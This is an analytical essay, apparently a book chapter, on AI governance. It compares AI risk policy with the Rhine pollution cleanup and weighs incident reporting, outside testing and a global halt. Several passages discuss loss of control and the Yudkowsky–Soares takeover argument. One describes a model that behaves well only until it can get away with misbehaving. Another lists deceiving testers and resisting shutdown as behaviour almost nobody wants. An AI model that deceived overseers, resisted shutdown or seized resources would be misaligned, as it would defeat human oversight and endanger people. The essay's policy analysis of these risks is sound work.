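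The Rhine's main cuts in toxic pollution took 17 years, and even after the Sandoz spill the governments did not adopt their joint program until the following year. If the AI trend continues, models' horizons will grow about 100-fold in the two years a government might take to write a rule. They would grow by 46% to 77% even during the wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposals.

Tenfold increases in an AI time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

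Errors in timing the human testers matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

Whether the trend applies to ordinary work is more doubtful. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about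 a year and a half behind the benchmark estimates. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizons grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the lag is probably getting longer.

AI still changes faster than river policy. Even a horizon that doubled only once a year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Oversight may not keep pace. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its staff had to produce harder ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff found none of those evaluations useful. Governments that can't keep up should prefer rules that remain useful as models improve, such as a duty to report accidents, over rules written for one ability.

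### What people can learn from failures

People on the Rhine could learn from their mistakes because the river recovered and water companies kept measuring it. Many AI failures can also be found and corrected. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, an auditor can find the pattern, and the employer can replace the program and invite the women to apply again. Employers, regulators and campaigners can repeat this process for years and get better at it.

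If people lost control of a very capable system, they might not get a chance to apply what they learned. Smaller failures beforehand would help only if they resembled the large one. A model that behaves well only because it can't yet get away with misbehaving may pass every test until it can.

*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) applies Rittel and Webber's ten features of wicked problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One feature is that every solution is a "one-shot operation" whose consequences nobody can undo. Doker also recommends flexible rules that governments keep revising. The two ideas are compatible if mistakes are harmful but survivable, as with a badly placed dam, but they conflict if the first serious mistake could leave nobody to revise the rules.

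A halt is easier to reverse than a release, since governments can lift it. But some of its harm would be permanent too, because people might die of diseases that faster research would have cured. So reversibility favors a halt only if a release could do much more harm than waiting.

### Few builders and many users

Frontier AI is most like the Rhine in that a few companies train the most capable models, just as a few chemical companies produced much of the river's pollution. Under common-pool theory, cooperation should be feasible here, provided outsiders can see what the companies are doing. The use of models that anyone can download is more like nitrogen from farms, which comes from many scattered sources and fell by only 8%. Agreements among governments and labs are therefore more likely to work for the training of new models than for their later use.

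Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, is less hopeful, arguing that everybody benefits from cooperating on climate change but not on AI. This exaggerates the difference. A country can gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, and the Rhine governments cooperated even though France and Germany caused most of the harm and the Dutch suffered it.

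Whether AI developers have a common interest also depends on what they believe about the danger. Each has a reason to win the race if they expect the winner to control a decisive technology, but they all have a reason to stop if they expect the winner to lose control of it. Evidence about whether developers can control the technology could therefore change their incentives as well as the debate.

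### Arguments for breadth

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that treating AI safety mainly as a way to prevent human extinction may exclude researchers who have other reasons to make AI safe, mislead the public about the range of safety problems, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt forecasts of extinction. To find out what the field covers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of almost 2,800 papers and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the few papers on existential risk fell in the smallest group, on undesirable behavior.

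The review is good evidence that safety researchers study many hazards, but weaker evidence of how they frame the problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms included words beginning with "robust", which would bring in many papers about noisy data, although they kept only papers that gave safety as a motive. They also acknowledge leaving out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion happens. Many writers on extinction publish there, so the review can't establish how common their view is.

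Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's remedy is also less plural than it sounds. They want to treat AI safety as an extension of engineering safety in fields such as aviation and medicine. Hierarchists would be comfortable with this, but people who think some systems should not exist would still find the framing biased against their view. Aviation became safe partly because people learned from crashes, which would not help with an irreversible failure.

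Their warning about resistance resembles Thompson and Verweij's argument that excluded groups obstruct policy. Researchers could test the warning with a survey that proposes the same rule to everyone, citing the danger of extinction to half the respondents and present harms to the other half, and then compares support. The literature review does not provide such evidence.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Because this forecast is uncertain and they don't expect everyone to agree with it, they favor policies that people with different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind the policies are wrong. Examples include research on AI's risks, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against cyberattacks.

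This rule works against drastic measures. Suppose a halt gains 100 points if AI is about to escape control and loses 10 points if it is not, while better incident reporting gains 5 points in the first case and loses nothing in the second. Only reporting passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because a halt does harm if the danger is not real. But the halt has the higher expected value for anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 9.5%.

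Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody knows this probability well enough to base a policy on it. They also argue that restricting AI to a few organizations would concentrate power and make society more fragile, so the harm from a needless halt could be far more than 10. If it were 100, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 51% to justify the halt. Their preference for modest policies therefore depends partly on how much harm they think drastic ones would do.

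### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) look for ways that researchers worried about AI's near-term effects can cooperate with those worried about its long-term effects. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same decision for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unsettled. For example, two judges may agree that a contract is void even though they have incompatible theories of law.

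A clumsy solution doesn't require shared reasons either, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Suppose one group wants incident reporting, outside testing and a waiting period before each release. Another wants incident reporting, outside testing and liability for harm. These groups could proceed in several ways:

- An incompletely theorized agreement would adopt reporting and testing, which both groups already want.
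- A portfolio would let each group pursue all its own measures separately.
- A clumsy solution would combine all four measures after the groups had answered each other's objections, perhaps by limiting the wait to 60 days and requiring insurance so that companies could pay for any harm.

Agreeing on a measure for different reasons is quicker than bargaining over rival plans, because nobody has to change position. But it leaves out whatever only one side has noticed, so the argument that each remedy covers part of the problem gives it little support. The compromise in Nocera Inferiore involved both, since residents first bargained over rival plans and then supported the result for different reasons.

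Groups also agree on less as more of them join. If there are 20 possible measures and each group independently accepts half, two groups will agree on about five measures and four groups on only about one. Real groups' preferences overlap more than this, because nearly everyone has some reason to want reliable information about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an encouraging example. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, as well as Narayanan, who rejects the forecasts behind that warning. But it is easier to agree to advise on a review of evidence than to agree on a law.

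### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that no combination of partial measures would be enough. Both work at MIRI, the nonprofit that wants a global off switch. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers train AI systems without designing their aims in detail, so they cannot reliably choose what a system will want.
2. A system much more capable than people, with aims even slightly different from theirs, would take over the resources that people need to live.
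3. Developers can experiment only on systems too weak to do this, and the methods that control those systems may fail on stronger ones. The first attempt that matters has to succeed.
4. One failure anywhere would kill everyone, so safety at a few careful labs is not enough.

They conclude that governments should stop superhuman AI development everywhere, monitor the computer chips it requires, and be prepared to use force to uphold the ban. In the terms of cultural theory, this is an "elegant" solution.

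Most of these steps are factual claims, so the number of people who disagree with them is not a reason to reject them. If all four are true, giving equal weight to someone who expects only ordinary product faults would be like letting the individualists' mistakes about volcanoes shape climate policy. But each step is open to doubt, which makes disaster less certain without making it unlikely. For example, developers might learn to choose an AI's aims more precisely, or its abilities might grow gradually enough for small failures to give useful warnings.

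Partial measures might be worth having even if they are not enough. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 10% chance of success, and partial measures would reduce this to 5% because politicians would think they had already acted. If those measures cut the remaining danger by 5%, the overall danger would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of its level with neither effort. The campaign alone would leave 90%, which is slightly better. But if the partial measures cut the remaining danger by half, only 47.5% would be left. Opposing them therefore makes sense only if they achieve very little or greatly reduce the chance of a halt.

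They might also make a halt more likely. A government that received regular reports of serious incidents would have better evidence for stopping, and inspectors who already tracked chips could enforce a ban sooner.

The treaties on ozone and climate suggest where a halt to AI development would be difficult. Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few important producers, which makes a ban easier to monitor. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI companies would have nothing comparable to sell in place of more capable models. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty also risked losing trade, while a country that secretly ignored an AI halt might gain a large advantage. Governments would therefore need much stronger inspections than the ozone treaty required. They could support this single strategy for different reasons, though. Some might not share Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons but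 sign because they feared a rival's AI more than their own.

### Which actions can rivals share?

People with incompatible framings can often support the same practical step. The table lists reasons that three kinds of people might have.

| Action | To prevent a catastrophe | To reduce present harm | To speed up progress | Where they will disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gives early warning of dangerous behavior | Helps injured people prove their case | Costs less than a licensing system | What counts as an incident and who may read the reports |
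| Outside testing | Checks labs' claims about control | Can reveal discrimination | Reassures customers | What to test for and whether failure blocks release |
| Protecting models from theft | Prevents uncontrolled copies | Makes misuse harder | Protects investment | How much a lab may keep secret |

Incident reporting can easily accommodate most of these interests. People worried about catastrophe will want reports of near misses in which nobody was hurt, while people worried about present harm will want reports of cases such as a family wrongly losing its benefits. The same form can have a section for each. Deciding what regulators must do with the reports is harder than collecting them.

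Outside testing raises similar difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. Newsroom America reports the resulting estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

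Someone who fears an AI race has a reason to accept the redactions, because the missing details could help competitors, while someone who thinks the public should judge the risk has a reason to object. Both may have wanted the assessment, but they disagree about its purpose. One possible compromise is to show the full evidence to a public body and publish a summary explaining how much each conclusion depends on that evidence.

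Halting and racing are harder to combine, because a lab can't stop training more capable models and also train them as fast as possible. A compromise, such as training at half speed, may satisfy neither side. If disaster comes once AI reaches a certain level of ability, slower progress only postpones it, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. Supporters of rapid progress would have to wait longer for the benefits.

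Some of those racing to build AI might still accept a halt. Accelerationists want more powerful AI even if nobody else is building it, but others race because they expect a rival to do so, and might prefer that everybody stopped. Reliable inspections could persuade this second group to stop without changing what they believe about AI, but would not satisfy the accelerationists. Ways to verify a halt are therefore worth developing before anyone agrees to one.

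### Does alignment have a technical core?

Several writers describe AI governance as a wicked problem or worse. Gruetzemacher calls it a tangle of "super wicked" problems, including AGI, job losses and military AI. The term comes from climate policy and describes problems in which time is running out, nobody has central authority, the people seeking a solution also contribute to the problem, and decision-makers give too little weight to the future. Labs that warn about the technology they are building are clearly contributing to a problem they want to solve. In 2018, Gruetzemacher's evidence that time was running out was that most experts expected AGI within 100 years. METR's figures now provide a much stronger reason for haste.

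*'Solving for X?'* (2021) gives ordinary problem-solving a larger role, calling it necessary but insufficient for AI's wicked problems. It also recommends looking for problems that nobody has defined yet, including ways new technology could disrupt governance itself. This is more useful than calling the whole field wicked, because engineers can finish some tasks while other people look for what those tasks leave out.

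Alignment contains both kinds of problem. Deciding what a system should do is often a wicked problem. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, in which a standard exists and a system could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, in which people have not yet settled on one. A hospital's software might learn from past records which patients are likely to survive. Nobody can tell from those records whether the last bed should go to the patient most likely to survive or to the one who has waited longest, and more data would only describe what doctors did before. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people ways to object, and to treat their dissent as evidence that the specification may be wrong.

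But some aims are much less controversial. Hardly anyone in the AI debate wants a model to deceive its testers, break into other companies' computers or resist being turned off. Once people have defined such behavior precisely, whether a training method prevents it is a technical question with a right answer. This part of alignment is not wicked, although it may be extremely difficult. It is not tame in Rittel and Webber's sense either, because the answer is harder to check than a chess problem's mate in five moves, since tests on today's models may not reveal how a much more capable one will behave.

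Cultural theory is little help with this core, since researchers should use the methods that work. But people outside the labs should have a say in how much evidence is enough before a release, since they share the risk of a wrong answer.

If developers solved the core problem and could reliably make a superhuman system do what they intended, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a halt. But people who object to the developers' power would have more reason to worry, because a company or government could use an obedient system against everyone else.
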